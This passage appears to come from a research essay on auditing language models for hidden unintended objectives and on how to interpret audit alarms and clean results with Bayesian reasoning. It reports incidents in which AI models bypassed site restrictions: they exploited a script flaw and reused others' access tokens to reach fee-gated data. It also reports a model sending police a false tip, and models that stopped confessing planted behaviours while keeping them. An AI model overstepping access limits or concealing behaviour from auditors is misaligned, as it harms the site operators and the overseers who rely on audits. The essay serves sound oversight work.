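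Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) adds milder cases. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two of them. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's online analysis tool and exploited a flaw in a server script to finish its calculations. Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to query data that normally requires a fee. Anthropic describes most of these actions as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish the task as given. An auditor could turn that description into a feature and check whether its weight in the recovered reward was already visible before release.

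One of the cases shows how hard it can be to label past incidents. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up example content and not trying to deceive anyone. It is unclear whether an audit of the model's objective should have predicted this, so referees would have to decide which incidents count before they see anyone's predictions.

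Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days afterwards, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Models without known incidents therefore can't be assumed to be clean controls, because they may have had incidents that nobody has discovered yet.

Hindsight is the other problem, because auditors who have read about PyPI will know which prompts to write. The neutral team could use AI auditors whose training data ends before the incidents, or mix the real incidents with invented ones and have auditors say which are likely for which model. A better solution is to register a recovered reward whenever a model is released and check it against the results of later tests. In December 2026, for instance, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported results from the security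 company Gray Swan, which measured how often models cheat in 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to double digits for models from several other developers, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. Auditors could predict the next such ranking.

### What an alarm and a clean result justify

Suppose a trial has established how often an audit detects objectives and how often it raises false alarms. What a result says about a particular model still depends on how common such objectives are. If $p$ is the share of models that have one, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

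$$P(\text{objective}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f},\qquad P(\text{objective}\mid\text{clean result})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

As an illustration, suppose 5% of models have a serious unintended objective and an audit detects 60% of them, which is about the rate AuditBench's best tool and Obj-Disco achieved. Suppose the audit also wrongly flags 10% of clean models, which is a guess. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have the objective, and the audit flags 30 of them along with 95 of the 950 clean models. So only 30 of the 125 flagged models, or 24%, have the objective. Of the 875 models that pass, 20 have it, or 2.3%.

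| Assumptions | Risk after an alarm | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of models affected, 60% detection, 10% false alarms | 24% | 2.3% |
| The same, but 1% false alarms | 76% | 2.1% |
| The same as the first row, but 90% detection | 32% | 0.6% |
| The same as the first row, but 30% of models affected | 72% | 16% |

A lower false alarm rate mainly makes alarms much more informative, while a higher detection rate mainly does the same for clean results. A developer who wants to use clean results to justify release should therefore care most about the detection rate, which is also the rate that tests on planted objectives are most likely to overestimate.

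An alarm that is right 24% of the time justifies holding the release while someone checks, but not scrapping the model or announcing that it is misaligned. Reward recovery makes that check easier than a bare warning would, because the developer can use a recovered term such as "agrees with users who are wrong" to choose which prompts to run on the tuned and reference models. Suppose this follow-up confirms 90% of true findings and 5% of false ones. A confirmed alarm is then right 85% of the time, and the developer should change the training before releasing the model. If the follow-up finds nothing, the risk falls to 3.2%, slightly below its level before the alarm, and the alarm is no longer a reason to wait.

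After a repair, the developer should audit again with new prompts and preferably another tool. After the AuditBench models were trained not to confess their planted behaviours, they confessed much less but still had the behaviours. Training against the evidence from one audit could likewise remove only what the auditor saw.

A clean result only cuts the risk that the model has an unintended objective from 5% to 2.3%, a factor of about 2.2. Monitoring after release, limits on what the model can access and other precautions become less valuable by the same factor, so a precaution that was worth three times its cost before the audit is still worth having. If the audit detects only 30% of natural objectives, a clean result leaves a risk of 3.9%. If the objective depends on a trigger that none of the prompts contained, the audit is no more likely to flag the model than it is to flag a clean one,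 and the risk stays at 5%.

The auditor's report should state what the result covers, as in this example: "We found no unintended objective on single-turn medical and coding prompts in English. In a blind trial on such prompts, this method found 60 of 100 planted objectives and raised false alarms on 10 of 100 clean models." Someone deciding on a release can weigh this result together with the stakes and their own estimate of how common such objectives are.

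A developer may need to keep testing after a clean result if the unintended objective would do enough damage. Suppose that, after a clean result, another month of testing would halve the remaining risk. If releasing a model with the objective would do 20 times as much damage as a month's delay, the extra month would prevent expected damage equal to about a quarter of the damage from the delay, so the developer should release. If it would do 100 times as much, the extra month would prevent 1.14 times the damage from the delay, so the developer should keep testing.
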